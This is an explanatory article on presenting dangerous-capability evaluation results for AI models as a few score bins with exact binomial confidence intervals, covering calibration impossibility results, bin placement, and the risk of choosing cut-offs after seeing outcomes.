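# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations as a few score bins with exact binomial intervals

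## What a binned capability report contains

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something, or help a person do something, that could lead to severe harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among AI developers, these evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model conducts on its own. Developers publish the results in model reports or system cards and use them to help decide how to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical example. Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on two earlier models.

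A binned capability report is one way to present the numbers behind such a decision. Evaluators sort the test runs into a few score ranges. For each range, they state how many runs there were, how many ended in the outcome people worry about, and how far chance alone could have moved that fraction. The result fits in a three-row table. The main difficulty is telling apart several quantities that all look like percentages.

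### Where the score comes from

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a forty-page laboratory protocol or a day-long attack on a test network is usually right in parts, so graders break the work into many small checks and add up the results. *PentestJudge* (2025), a method for grading AI agents that carry out practice break-ins on computer networks, splits the job into smaller and smaller parts until each remaining item is a yes-or-no question. Every item has a weight for its importance. The grade of each part is the weighted average of the items directly below it, and repeating this calculation at each level gives one final number.

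The rubrics in *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, have 74 to 170 yes-or-no items per scenario. Weights can be negative, and a critically detrimental move counts −9 so that partial credit elsewhere cannot make up for it. With a hundred items of unequal weight, the total has so many possible values across the scale that two runs will rarely share one, so the score is continuous for practical purposes.

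Here a *run* is one attempt by the model at one task, the *score* is the continuous number that an evaluation assigns to a run, and the *suite* is the whole set of tasks. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported scores of 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks and treated anything above 0.80 as notable. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.79 on the first task. The newer model did slightly better on that task and crossed the 0.80 threshold, but the two scores alone don't show how much more likely work graded 0.81 is to succeed than work graded 0.79.

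On some scales, scores have defined meanings. Graders using *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, give whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and reserve an 8 for work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. An 8 is still a grade, and it doesn't establish that scientists accept 80% of the work that receives it.

The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative" assessments, in which developers compare a new model with one they already consider safe, and a lower score on the same tests may be enough to conclude that the new model is safe too. It also describes assessments that test whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack, or that simulate a large part of the attack, and for these someone has to connect the score to an event.

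### The outcome needs its own judge

That event is the *outcome*. It either happened or did not, and it is judged separately from the score. For example, an outcome could be that experts who read the finished work find it usable. Whether the work scored above 0.8 is also a yes-or-no question, but it isn't an outcome because the score itself determines the answer.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office assistants working in simulated email, calendar and document services, uses the second kind of definition. On the tasks that test performance rather than safety, each run gets a score from 0 to 1, and a run counts as a success at 0.8 or more. This is a sensible way to compute a headline success rate, but in a binned report the success rates would add nothing to the scores. Whatever the model did, every bin wholly below 0.8 would show 0% success and every bin starting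 at 0.8 or higher would show 100%. A bin that straddles 0.8 would show only the share of its scores that were at or above 0.8.

A separately judged outcome can differ considerably from the score, as an example from software engineering shows. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines a benchmark in which automated tests decide whether an AI agent has fixed a real software bug. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. After adjusting for noise in the reviews, METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Pass rates from the automated tests were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. METR does not read the gap as a fundamental limit on capability, because the agents had one attempt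 each and no chance to respond to feedback.

Three details of that study carry over to any binned report.

The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written a patch, but they were not blind to the score, because METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. A judge who knows that a run scored 0.9 may look for reasons to approve it, which would raise the high bin's approval rate.

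METR also counted patches that failed the tests as failures without sending most of them to a maintainer. A check of 31 such patches, covering 27 bugs, found only one bug where the tests had rejected a valid fix, so the shortcut seems to have introduced little error here. It would be a bad practice in a dangerous-capability report because it sets the success frequency in the lowest bin to zero by assumption, and readers who care about safety will want to know whether low-scoring runs ever produce something usable.

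Expert verdicts also contain error. When METR resubmitted human-written patches that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. A confidence interval computed from the verdicts does not include this error.

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), came closer to the design a binned report needs. The researchers drew one run per task at random, judged by hand whether its patch could be merged without substantial extra work, and only then compared their verdicts with the test scores.

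The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of judge. Carter Musheno's CSIS explainer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) describes two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Writing a feasible protocol and completing the laboratory work are both legitimate outcomes, but the same set of scores could go with a high frequency of the first and a near-zero frequency of the second, so a table headed only "success" would be nearly impossible to interpret.

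### An invented example

The following data are invented, and later sections use them again. Evaluators run a model once on each of 60 different tasks. Each run gets a rubric score from 0 to 1. Experts who do not see the scores read the finished work and decide whether it is usable. Before anyone looks at a result, the evaluators fix two score cut-offs, 0.35 and 0.70.

A *bin* is a range of scores whose runs the evaluators report together. The two cut-offs make three bins, and runs that scored 0.36, 0.62 and 0.69 all belong to the middle one. This invented example has exactly 20 runs in each bin for convenience, but cut-offs fixed in advance will normally give unequal numbers.

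| Bin | Score | Runs | Usable | Observed frequency | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.35 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1–24.9% |
| Middle | 0.35 to below 0.70 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 15.4–59.2% |
| High | 0.70 and above | 20 | 16 | 80% | 56.3–94.3% |

The *observed frequency* is the share of runs in a bin that had the outcome. In the middle row, it is 7 out of 20, or 35%. It describes only these 60 runs, so later runs of the model would not change it.

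Readers mostly want to know about future runs, so they need the *bin probability*. This is the long-run share of usable results among all runs that would fall in the bin if the evaluators could keep drawing new tasks from the same source. For example, if the experts would approve 3,100 of ten thousand middle-bin runs, the bin probability would be about 31%. Nobody knows the true figure, and the 35% is an estimate of it from twenty cases.

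A *confidence interval* is a range, computed from the data, that shows how far off such an estimate could plausibly be. The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If many teams repeated the whole study with fresh tasks and each computed an interval for the middle bin, at least 95% of those intervals would, in the long run, contain the true bin probability. Statisticians call that share the *coverage*. The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, and its coverage is at least the stated level as long as the runs are independent draws from one population.

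The table also needs accompanying text. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state the number of test items, the scoring method, how human graders worked and how well they agreed, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty. A binned report needs all of this. It should also define the outcome in a sentence and say whether the judges saw the scores and when the evaluators chose the cut-offs.

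### What each row claims

In the low row, where the model scored below 0.35, experts found the work usable in 1 of 20 runs. That count is compatible with a bin probability anywhere from about one in a thousand to just under a quarter, so it does not support the claim that low-scoring runs are harmless.

In the middle row, the experts approved 7 of 20 runs, and the interval is about 15% to 59%. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether work at these scores is usable in a small minority of runs or in slightly more than half.

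The high row is the firmest of the three in that its whole interval lies above one half. The data support the claim that, at scores of 0.70 and up, this model produces usable work more often than not on tasks like these under the same test conditions. The true rate could be anywhere from a little over half to nearly 100%.

The middle and high intervals overlap slightly, between 56.3% and 59.2%, but there is still good evidence that the two bins differ. Fisher's exact test comparing 7 out of 20 with 16 out of 20 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.01, so a gap this large would be unusual if the two bin probabilities were equal.

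Bins preserve some of the difference between low-scoring and high-scoring runs, which a single overall approval rate loses. The experts approved 24 of the 60 runs, or 40%. If future suites resemble this one, somebody who announced a 40% chance of approval for every run of this model would be *calibrated*, meaning that each stated probability matches how often the outcome occurs among the cases given that probability. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which she announced a 30% chance. But a run that scored 0.2 would get the same 40% as one that scored 0.9, so the reader would learn nothing about how they differ.

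### Why a score of 0.62 is not a 62% chance

Suppose a report on the same data instead said, "This run scored 0.62, so the probability is 62%." That sentence looks more precise than the table, and the 0.62 does come from the data.

A rubric score of 0.62 is the share of rubric points a run earned. Although it lies between 0 and 1, it is not the probability that the work would satisfy an expert, because it depends on how the items are weighted. For example, a run might earn 62 of 100 points and miss several items, including one worth 12. If the designers double that item's weight, the total becomes 112 and the score drops to 62/112, about 0.55, even though the work and its chance of satisfying an expert are unchanged.

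It could turn out to match one. If experts approved 62% of the runs that score about 0.62, and likewise up and down the scale, the scores would be calibrated and the sentence would have something behind it. That is an empirical claim, and someone would have to check it against outcomes. In the invented data the run sits in a bin where the experts approved 7 of 20. The value 62% lies just above that bin's interval, which is awkward for the sentence but does not refute it, because the interval describes the whole range from 0.35 to 0.70 and not the single point 0.62. (No suite of finite size can give a useful guarantee for that single point without assumptions about how outcomes vary with score, as the next section explains.)

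The words "the probability" can also mislead, because they suggest a *per-instance probability*, the chance of the outcome for one particular task or run given everything about it. Suppose the model scored 0.62 on each of two tasks. If the evaluators reran each task a hundred times, the experts might approve 95 attempts at one and 5 at the other. With a single run per task, the evaluators cannot detect this difference. They can report that experts found the work usable in 7 of the 20 runs that scored from 0.35 to below 0.70, with a 95% interval of 15.4–59.2%.

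## Why a continuous score has to be grouped to carry a guarantee

The count of 7 out of 20 describes the whole middle bin. A reader who sees a score of 0.62 would rather know the *outcome rate* at 0.62, the long-run share of usable work among runs with exactly that score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that if a report states this rate for every value of a continuous score, the margin of error stays wide however many runs accumulate, unless someone assumes something about how outcomes vary with score.

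The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it must hold whatever the relation between score and outcome, provided the runs are independent draws from one population. The Clopper-Pearson intervals in the three-row table have this property, but only for bin probabilities.

### Calibration with a tolerance

Suppose evaluators use their finished runs to build a rule that turns each score into a stated probability. No finite sample can make such a rule perfectly calibrated, because evaluators can only estimate even the overall approval rate. So Gupta and colleagues allow some slack. Write h for the probability that the rule states for a new run, and r for the true outcome rate among all runs that get the same h. The rule is (ε, α)-calibrated if

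|r − h| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α.

Here ε is the tolerated error and α is the highest allowed failure rate. With both at 0.1, a stated 30% means that the true rate lies between 20% and 40%, and this may fail at most one time in ten. The one-in-ten limit covers chance both in which runs the evaluators used to build the rule and in which new run somebody applies it to.

*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of a rule that meets this definition despite large errors in some cases. The rule predicts 20% for nine-tenths of cases and 80% for the remaining tenth, while the true rates are 30% and 60%. The error is 10 points for most cases and 20 points for the rest, so the rule is (0.1, 0.1)-calibrated even though every 80% prediction is off by twice the tolerance. The paper also defines a stricter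 version, in which the error must stay within ε for all predicted values at once, and the same rule needs ε = 0.2 to meet it. Readers of a capability report often care most about the few highest-scoring runs, so they have reason to prefer the strict version. The impossibility result concerns the lenient version, but it also applies to the strict one, because any rule that meets the strict version also meets the lenient one.

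### From calibration to intervals and back

The first step of the argument mostly restates calibration as a confidence interval. If a rule is (ε, α)-calibrated, the range from h − ε to h + ε has width 2ε and contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α.

Conversely, a confidence interval for each score can be turned into a stated probability by taking the interval's midpoint. Whenever the interval contains the true rate, the midpoint is within half the interval's width of that rate, so ε is half the width of the widest interval. On the invented table, this gives stated probabilities of 12.5%, 37.3% and 75.3% for the low, middle and high bins. These differ from the observed frequencies because Clopper-Pearson intervals are asymmetric around the observed frequency unless the count is exactly half. With 20 runs in a bin, the widest possible interval comes from a count of 10 and runs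 from 27.2% to 72.8%, so rules built this way have ε of about 0.23 at α = 0.05.

Because of this equivalence, a good calibration guarantee at every score requires short confidence intervals at every score. Such intervals are not available, as the next step shows.

### Two worlds that look the same

Imagine two worlds in which the evaluators might be working.

In the coin-flip world, every run has a 50% chance of being usable, whatever its score, so the outcome rate at 0.62 is 0.5.

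In the fixed-answer world, each possible score always has the same outcome. For example, work that scores 0.6213 is always usable, and work that scores 0.6214 never is. Usable and unusable scores are equally common and are mixed without any pattern across the whole scale. The outcome rate at any given score is therefore exactly 0 or 1.

Now the evaluators collect 60 runs with 60 different scores. In both worlds, about half of the runs are usable, with no pattern to which half, so no statistical method can determine which world produced the data. Two runs with the same score would help, because the chance that only one of them is usable is one half in the coin-flip world and zero in the fixed-answer world. But a continuous score almost never repeats, however many runs the evaluators collect.

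A distribution-free interval has to be valid whether the outcomes are coin flips or already settled. At a score of 0.62, it must usually contain 0.5 in case they are coin flips, and it must also usually contain the settled answer, 0 or 1, in case they aren't.

Gupta and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof by resampling. From any population in which scores never repeat, we draw a list of a million runs, each with its score and outcome. We then treat that list as the population and draw 60 runs plus one new run from it, with replacement. Each score occurs only once on the list, so the outcome rate at that score is the recorded outcome. The interval has to be valid for this population too, so it contains the new run's outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

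The last step extends this result from the list to the original population. When 61 draws come from a list of a million, the chance that any entry turns up twice is about 0.2%. If none does, the 61 runs have exactly the same distribution as 61 fresh draws from the original population. A longer list makes the chance of a repeat arbitrarily small, so the interval must contain the new run's outcome with probability at least 1 − α in the original population too.

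Statisticians call a set with that property a *prediction set*, because it predicts the outcome of one case rather than a long-run rate. Normally a prediction set has to be much wider than a confidence interval. For example, someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times knows its rate of heads very precisely but still can't say how the next toss will land. This distinction remains under the usual smoothness assumptions but disappears here, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call surprising in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

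### The size of the unavoidable error

Suppose α = 0.1 and the evaluators are in the coin-flip world. Their interval contains the true rate, 0.5, at least 90% of the time. By the argument above, it also contains the new run's outcome at least 90% of the time, so it contains both at least 80% of the time. Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, an interval that contains both is at least 0.5 wide, and the average width is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For any α below one half, the same steps give a lower bound on the average width of 0.5 × (1 − 2α), or 0.5 − α.

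An (ε, α)-calibrated rule supplies intervals of width 2ε. That width must be at least 0.4, so ε is at least 0.2. At this confidence level, a report that gives "62%" for a run scoring 0.62 can attach no distribution-free margin narrower than 42% to 82%, however many runs there are.

The figure of 0.2 is generous, and the older, per-instance version of the result gives a harsher one. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) showed that when no two cases share the same features, an interval for the probability of an outcome given all the measured features of a case must also serve as a prediction set. She credits a closely related proposition to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, whose construction would have been enough for the proof. Gupta and colleagues extended the idea from features to scores, which is the form relevant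 to a report.

Barber also worked out how short the intervals can be. In another world that looks like coin-flipping, besides the fixed-answer one, each score has its own outcome rate, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sixty runs with different scores would again show about half usable and no pattern. A valid interval there must contain the score's rate with probability at least 1 − α. The rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that an interval contains it equals the interval's width. The average width must therefore be at least 1 − α. For α = 0.1 that is 0.9, which puts ε at 0.45 or more. An estimate of 50% for every run is always within 0.5 of the truth, so a guarantee with ε = 0.45 is almost useless.

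The bound depends on how uncertain the outcomes are. If every run has a 5% chance of success, Barber's formula at α = 0.1 gives a minimum average width of 0.25. The limit is milder when successes are rare because the outcome is nearly always 0, and an interval can usually contain it without being wide. Even so, an average width of 0.25 is large for a success rate of 0.05.

Some obvious ways to relax the requirements don't help. Barber's intervals already need to be right only on average over new cases, not at each one. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that its lower bound on width stays the same even if the evaluators know exactly how the scores are distributed, because the difficulty comes entirely from how outcomes depend on scores. Replacing the separate intervals with one figure for a fitted curve's average error doesn't help either. Angelopoulos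 and colleagues prove that in the coin-flip world, any such figure that is a valid upper bound for every population must usually be at least 0.25, whatever the sample size.

### Which methods can pass

Evaluators often convert scores to probabilities by rescaling them. Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses a model's confidence by a single factor. Both are one-to-one, so different scores always get different probabilities.

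One-to-one rescalings fail because they don't group runs that had different scores. The runs to which the rule assigns 41% are exactly the runs that scored 0.62, and no distribution-free method can reliably estimate the outcome rate among them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no one-to-one rescaling can have a distribution-free error that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They conjecture, but did not prove, that the same holds for every parametric method with continuous output.

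With binning, the interval has to contain the approval probability for a whole bin instead of the rate at a single score. In the coin-flip world, experts would approve half of all middle-bin runs. In the fixed-answer world, half of the scores in the middle bin belong to usable work, so experts would again approve half. The bin probability is therefore the same in both worlds, even though the rate at 0.62 differs. Within a bin, the outcomes are also independent yes-or-no draws with the same probability, even if the runs themselves differ. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any fixed, finite set of bins, the error shrinks to zero at a rate that depends on how many runs are in the bin with the fewest.

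Isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never goes down as the score goes up, can also satisfy the condition. The fitted curve is made of flat steps, each of which groups a range of scores. Gupta and colleagues say only that it can potentially satisfy the condition, and their proof covers only binning. The data determine where the steps fall, and a step may contain only one run, so this grouping does not automatically give useful intervals.

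### How much grouping the theorem requires

The theorem requires far less grouping than three bins. Its proof breaks down as soon as the possible outputs form a *countable* set, one that could in principle be written out as a list, even an endless one. Gupta and Ramdas restate the requirement as a limit on how many different probabilities the rule may produce, which must be "at most countable". Scores rounded to three decimals meet this requirement because they have only 1,001 possible values.

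Strictly speaking, every score that an evaluation has produced comes from a finite set of possible values. A rubric with 100 yes-or-no items, for example, has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible totals. With unlimited data, each total would eventually recur often enough for evaluators to estimate its rate.

So the theorem never applies exactly to a real rubric. In practice, it matters whether scores repeat in the data, and Lee and Barber found that the approximate threshold is the square of the sample size, which is 3,600 for 60 runs. When the number of values that carry most of the probability is far above that square, nearly every score appears at most once and the discrete scale behaves like a continuous one. When it is far below, intervals can begin to shrink. If scores were spread evenly over the 101 whole percentages, 60 runs would contain about 17 or 18 pairs of equal scores. On a scale from 0 to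 1, there would be about two pairs at three decimals and almost certainly none at six.

Matching pairs are useful because they help tell the two worlds apart. Lee and Barber's method starts from a guessed curve, uses the repeated scores to measure how far off the curve is, and widens the interval everywhere by a corresponding amount. Its intervals can shrink even when there are more possible scores than runs, so that most scores never occur in the data. However, their threshold describes how widths behave as samples grow. For yes-or-no outcomes, the constants in their lower bound keep the bound below about 0.083 at any sample size, so it gives no useful figure for a suite of 60.

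The bins in a capability report are coarse because there are few runs, not because the theorem requires coarse bins. Reporting each whole percentage separately would be legitimate, but 60 runs would average fewer than one per value, and a value with only one run, if that run is usable, has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 2.5% to 100%. Scores that already come in a few grades, like the whole numbers from 0 to 10 in K-Bench, meet the theorem's condition without further grouping. An evaluator might still merge grades, because 60 runs spread evenly over those eleven grades would leave only five or six per grade, and 3 usable runs out of 6 give an interval from about 12% to 88%.

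### Curves for readers who accept the assumptions

If a reader assumes that the outcome rate changes gradually with the score, runs at 0.60 and 0.64 become evidence about 0.62. This assumption rules out the fixed-answer world, where work graded 0.6213 could always be usable and work graded 0.6214 never. It would be very strange for such a small difference in score to matter that much.

With these assumptions, the error shrinks as runs are added. If the relation follows a simple parametric curve, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. If we assume only a limit on how steeply the rate can change along a single score, the error shrinks with the cube root, as Barber's summary of the classical results implies, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. Anyone who accepts the assumed shape can legitimately report a fitted curve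 of this sort, and its merits as a format come up later.

The smoothness assumption can't come from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the standard intervals for smooth curves rely on knowing how smooth the curve is. An analyst who knows only a minimum level of smoothness must use the widths for that minimum, even if the true curve is much smoother. An analyst who assumes no minimum again gets intervals that never shrink.

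The outcome rate may not always change smoothly with a rubric score. If graders weight one essential step of a protocol heavily, work may nearly always include that step when it scores just above a certain total and lack it when it scores just below. The outcome rate could then jump within a few hundredths of a point, and a two-parameter S-curve fitted to the whole scale would smooth out the jump.

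### Whether any of this matters for 60 tasks

A practical evaluator could object that the argument is irrelevant to their work. It concerns the worst case over all conceivable populations and is usually stated for unlimited data, whereas the evaluator has 60 tasks and a population that is surely not the worst one. Such an evaluator would think it more honest to fit a sensible curve and put the effort into better judging.

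The earlier distribution-free guarantee for binning should not dictate the design of a small suite, because it requires far more cases than binning has needed in practice. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that, for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, it requires about 17,500 cases when evaluators use part of the data to place ten bins of roughly equal size and the rest to estimate the rates. They judged this conservative, and found that far fewer cases were enough on a data set of credit defaults. With 1,000 cases, the split method came within 0.05 of the true rate for about 63% of test cases, and a version that used all the data for both steps did so for about 79%.

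But part of the objection rests on a misunderstanding. The limit on continuous scores holds at every sample size, and its statement mentions large samples only because one would have expected them to help. With 60 runs split evenly among three fixed bins, the exact intervals give a distribution-free ε of about 0.23 at α = 0.05. Without grouping, Barber's bound puts ε at 0.475 or more for the same α, when simply reporting "50%" every time achieves 0.5. So even on a suite this small, grouping provides a rough guarantee where there would otherwise be practically none.

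The objection is right about accuracy, since the theorem doesn't show that three bins predict outcomes better than a fitted curve does on 60 tasks. The curve will probably do better if the true relation is close to its assumed shape, because it uses every run to inform every score. But the theorem gives an interval for each bin that doesn't depend on the shape of that relation. A developer and an outside critic may disagree about whether success climbs steadily with the rubric score or jumps at some threshold. Both can still accept a bin's interval if they agree that the runs are independent draws from the population they care about, whereas a curve's interval is valid only for those who accept its assumed shape.

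## Where to draw the bin boundaries

Even if the runs are independent draws, a bin's interval is not valid if the evaluators moved a boundary after seeing which runs the experts approved. In the invented example, they fixed the cut-offs at 0.35 and 0.70 before anyone looked at a result. They could instead have used bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of runs, which can also give valid intervals under the same condition.

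### Cut-offs fixed beforehand

Fixed cut-offs work best when the scale has a natural dividing line. On K-Bench's scale, an 8 means acceptable with minor edits, so readers know roughly what a bin starting at 8 contains.

A rubric total between 0 and 1 often has no natural cut-off. Evaluators can then take their cut-offs from an earlier model, for example by finding the score above which experts approved most of its work. They can examine the earlier model's outcomes freely, because the new model's runs are fresh data, but the new model should also attempt different tasks. If both models attempt the same 60 tasks, a quirk that made one task easy for the old model may make it easy for the new one too, and the cut-off will fit the new outcomes better than it should.

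The proof by Gupta and colleagues for bins fixed in advance assumes only that the runs are independent and that each bin contains at least one run. It holds wherever the cut-offs are placed, so a badly placed cut-off makes the intervals wide but still correct. This usually happens when the new model scores much higher or lower than expected and nearly all of its runs land in one bin.

### Equal-width bins

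With three equal-width bins, the boundaries fall at one third and two thirds of the score range, whatever the rubric measures. Evaluators don't need to know anything about the scores to set these boundaries, and they can't tune them once the number of bins is fixed.

Scores are rarely spread evenly. Suppose that 50 of a strong model's 60 runs score above two thirds, 8 fall in the middle bin and 2 are in the lowest. If neither of those two is usable, the bottom row shows 0% with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 84%. The interval is valid but too wide to show whether low-scoring work is harmless. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that image classifiers' confidence scores were similarly skewed, so equal-width binning put most cases in the top bin.

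Bins with few cases also make the plot unstable. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted observed frequencies for one summer of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The same forecasts gave drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the 10-bin plot had a sharp spike that they attribute to a sparsely filled bin. Someone who draws all three plots and publishes the tidiest has used the outcomes to choose the boundaries, even though each set of boundaries looks as if it came from a fixed rule.

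### What happens when the outcomes move a cut-off

Return to the high bin of the invented table, where experts approved 16 of 20 runs. Suppose its four lowest-scoring runs were as follows.

| Score | Expert verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | not usable |
| 0.72 | not usable |
| 0.73 | usable |
| 0.74 | not usable |

An evaluator notices this and decides that "high" should start at 0.75. The high bin now has 15 usable runs out of 16 (94%), with a nominal interval of 69.8–99.8%. The four removed runs join the middle bin, which goes from 7 out of 20 to 8 out of 24 (33%). Both bins look purer, although the runs are the same.

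A dividing line at 0.75 may be better, but luck in a few verdicts would have made it just as tempting. The Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't allow for luck influencing the choice of boundary, because it assumes that the evaluators would have reported this bin however the verdicts came out.

Suppose the evaluators are in the coin-flip world, where the chance is 50% for every run, and 20 runs score 0.70 or more. If the cut-off stays at 0.70, the 95% interval misses the true 50% in about 4% of studies. Suppose the evaluators also try every higher cut-off and report one whose interval excludes 50% whenever they can find one. Counting all possible sequences of 20 verdicts shows that they succeed in 10.7% of studies, more than twice the 5% maximum for a 95% interval. This search moves only one edge of one bin, and searching over both edges would produce more false results.

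Medical researchers have measured the same problem on real data. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 44,503 people who had taken a depression questionnaire and drew 1,000 mock studies of 100 people each from the pool. They chose the cut-off that worked best in each study. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, although the best cut-off for the whole pool was 8. On average, this method also overstated sensitivity, the share of depressed people whom the questionnaire flags, by 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people per study, the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. When they used a cut-off of 8 in every study, the average error was below one point at every sample size.

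The 6.4 points don't carry over to a capability report, because sensitivity isn't a bin frequency. But a mock study of 100 people included only about ten with depression, and a capability suite with 24 usable runs doesn't provide much more data.

### Equal-count bins and using the data twice

Equal-count binning avoids bins with very few runs. The evaluators sort the runs by score and cut the list into equal parts, so the boundaries are *quantiles* of the scores. With three bins, the boundaries fall about one third and two thirds of the way up the list.

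This looks like the same problem, since the runs that set the boundaries also supply the frequencies. The cautious remedy is *sample splitting*, in which the evaluators divide the runs at random, use one half to place the boundaries and count outcomes only in the other half. They can then use even the first half's outcomes to choose the boundaries. On a suite of 60, though, this leaves about ten runs per bin, which widens the interval. It is 18.7–81.3% for 5 usable runs out of 10, against 27.2–72.8% for 10 out of 20.

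Gupta and Ramdas showed that splitting is almost entirely unnecessary when the boundaries depend only on the scores. This follows from a property of *order statistics*, the values of a sample sorted from lowest to highest.

Suppose there are 62 runs, and the evaluators decide in advance to put the first boundary at the 21st-lowest score, which turns out to be 0.41. They then know that exactly 20 runs scored below 0.41, but nothing else about those runs. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, given the boundary, these runs behave exactly like 20 independent draws from the part of the population that scores below 0.41. The same is true of the runs between two boundaries, and scores outside a bin don't affect the result. Each draw includes the run's verdict as well as its score, so each of the 20 runs has the same chance of being usable, the bin probability, as the binomial formula requires.

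The run at the boundary is an exception. Its score is exactly 0.41, so its chance of being usable is the outcome rate at 0.41 and not the average over the bin. The algorithm therefore leaves it out of the count:

1. Fix the number of bins, B, before the test. With n runs, compute (n + 1)/B. For 62 runs and three bins this is 21.
2. Sort the runs by score and keep each verdict attached to its run.
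3. Take the runs at positions 21 and 42. Their scores are the two boundaries.
4. In each bin, count the usable runs strictly between the boundary runs. These are positions 1–20, 22–41 and 43–62, so each bin has 20 runs.
5. Give any later run the observed frequency of the bin in which its score falls. A score equal to a boundary belongs to the bin above it.

The procedure discards B − 1 runs, here two out of 62. With 60 runs, the positions must be rounded, so two bins keep 19 runs and the third keeps 20.

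An older version of the method, from 2001, counts each boundary run in the bin below it. Gupta and Ramdas prove a guarantee for that version too, but the margin of error grows by one divided by the number of runs per bin. The increase is negligible with hundreds of runs per bin but reaches five percentage points with 20, so evaluators with a small suite should leave the boundary runs out. They can still print the verdicts for those two runs below the table.

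The proof covers boundaries at positions that the evaluators chose beforehand. The exact guarantee doesn't follow for a rule such as "cut at the widest gap between scores", because a wide gap carries information about the runs around it. Such a rule still can't favour bins that look pure, since it doesn't use the verdicts.

### What splitting cost on real data

Gupta and Ramdas measured the loss from splitting on their credit-default data, covering 30,000 clients. They built a scoring model on half the records. They then drew n records for calibration and 5,000 for testing from the other half, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results. All methods used ten bins.

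The target was the lenient (0.1, 0.1) standard, which at least 90% of cases must meet. This took about 500 calibration records without splitting and about 1,000 with a half-and-half split. Both left roughly 50 records per bin for estimating the frequency, so splitting seems to have required only the extra records used to set the boundaries.

The proven guarantees for the unsplit method require more data. For ten bins, 1,500 records are enough for the lenient standard and 2,900 for the strict one, which covers every bin at once. These guarantees are distribution-free, whereas the figure of 500 comes from a single data set on loan defaults, which may well be easier to predict than expert verdicts on laboratory protocols. Few dangerous-capability suites have even 500 judged runs.

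In the same experiment, equal-width binning did well on the lenient standard because most cases sat in well-filled bins, but it failed on the strict one because the few cases in thin bins got poor estimates. In a capability report, the thin bin could easily be the highest-scoring one.

### Ties and runs on a boundary

The order-statistics argument assumes that no two scores are equal. If three runs share the score at position 21, the sorted list doesn't determine which of them is the boundary run. Gupta and Ramdas recommend breaking ties "arbitrarily but consistently", which they do by adding a tiny random number to every score, including those of later runs. The random numbers must be independent of the verdicts, because if an evaluator ranked the usable runs above the others in a tie, the verdicts would affect where the boundary falls.

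Assigning tied runs to bins at random is correct but awkward when scores are whole grades from 0 to 10. A boundary may fall among the runs graded 7, so that some would go at random to the middle bin and others to the high bin. It would be hard to explain to a policymaker why two runs with the same grade appear in different rows. For such scales, fixed cut-offs between grades are better, even if the bins end up with unequal numbers of runs.

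Fixed cut-offs also need a convention for scores that fall exactly on them. In the invented table, a run at exactly 0.70 counts as high. The comparison should use the unrounded score, because a run that scored 0.6996 belongs in the middle bin even though it appears as 0.70 in a table with two decimals.

### When the frequency falls as the score rises

Suppose another suite gives 9 usable runs out of 20 in the middle bin and 7 out of 20 in the high bin. Chance alone could easily produce such a small reversal, but readers will find it odd, and evaluators will want to merge the two bins into one with 16 out of 40.

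A standard rule for doing this is the *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm*. Whenever a group of higher scores has a lower frequency than the group just below it, the algorithm pools the two, repeating until the frequencies never fall as scores rise. Dimitriadis and colleagues start from the individual forecasts and use the algorithm to form all the bins, which removes the arbitrary choice among 9, 10 and 11 bins.

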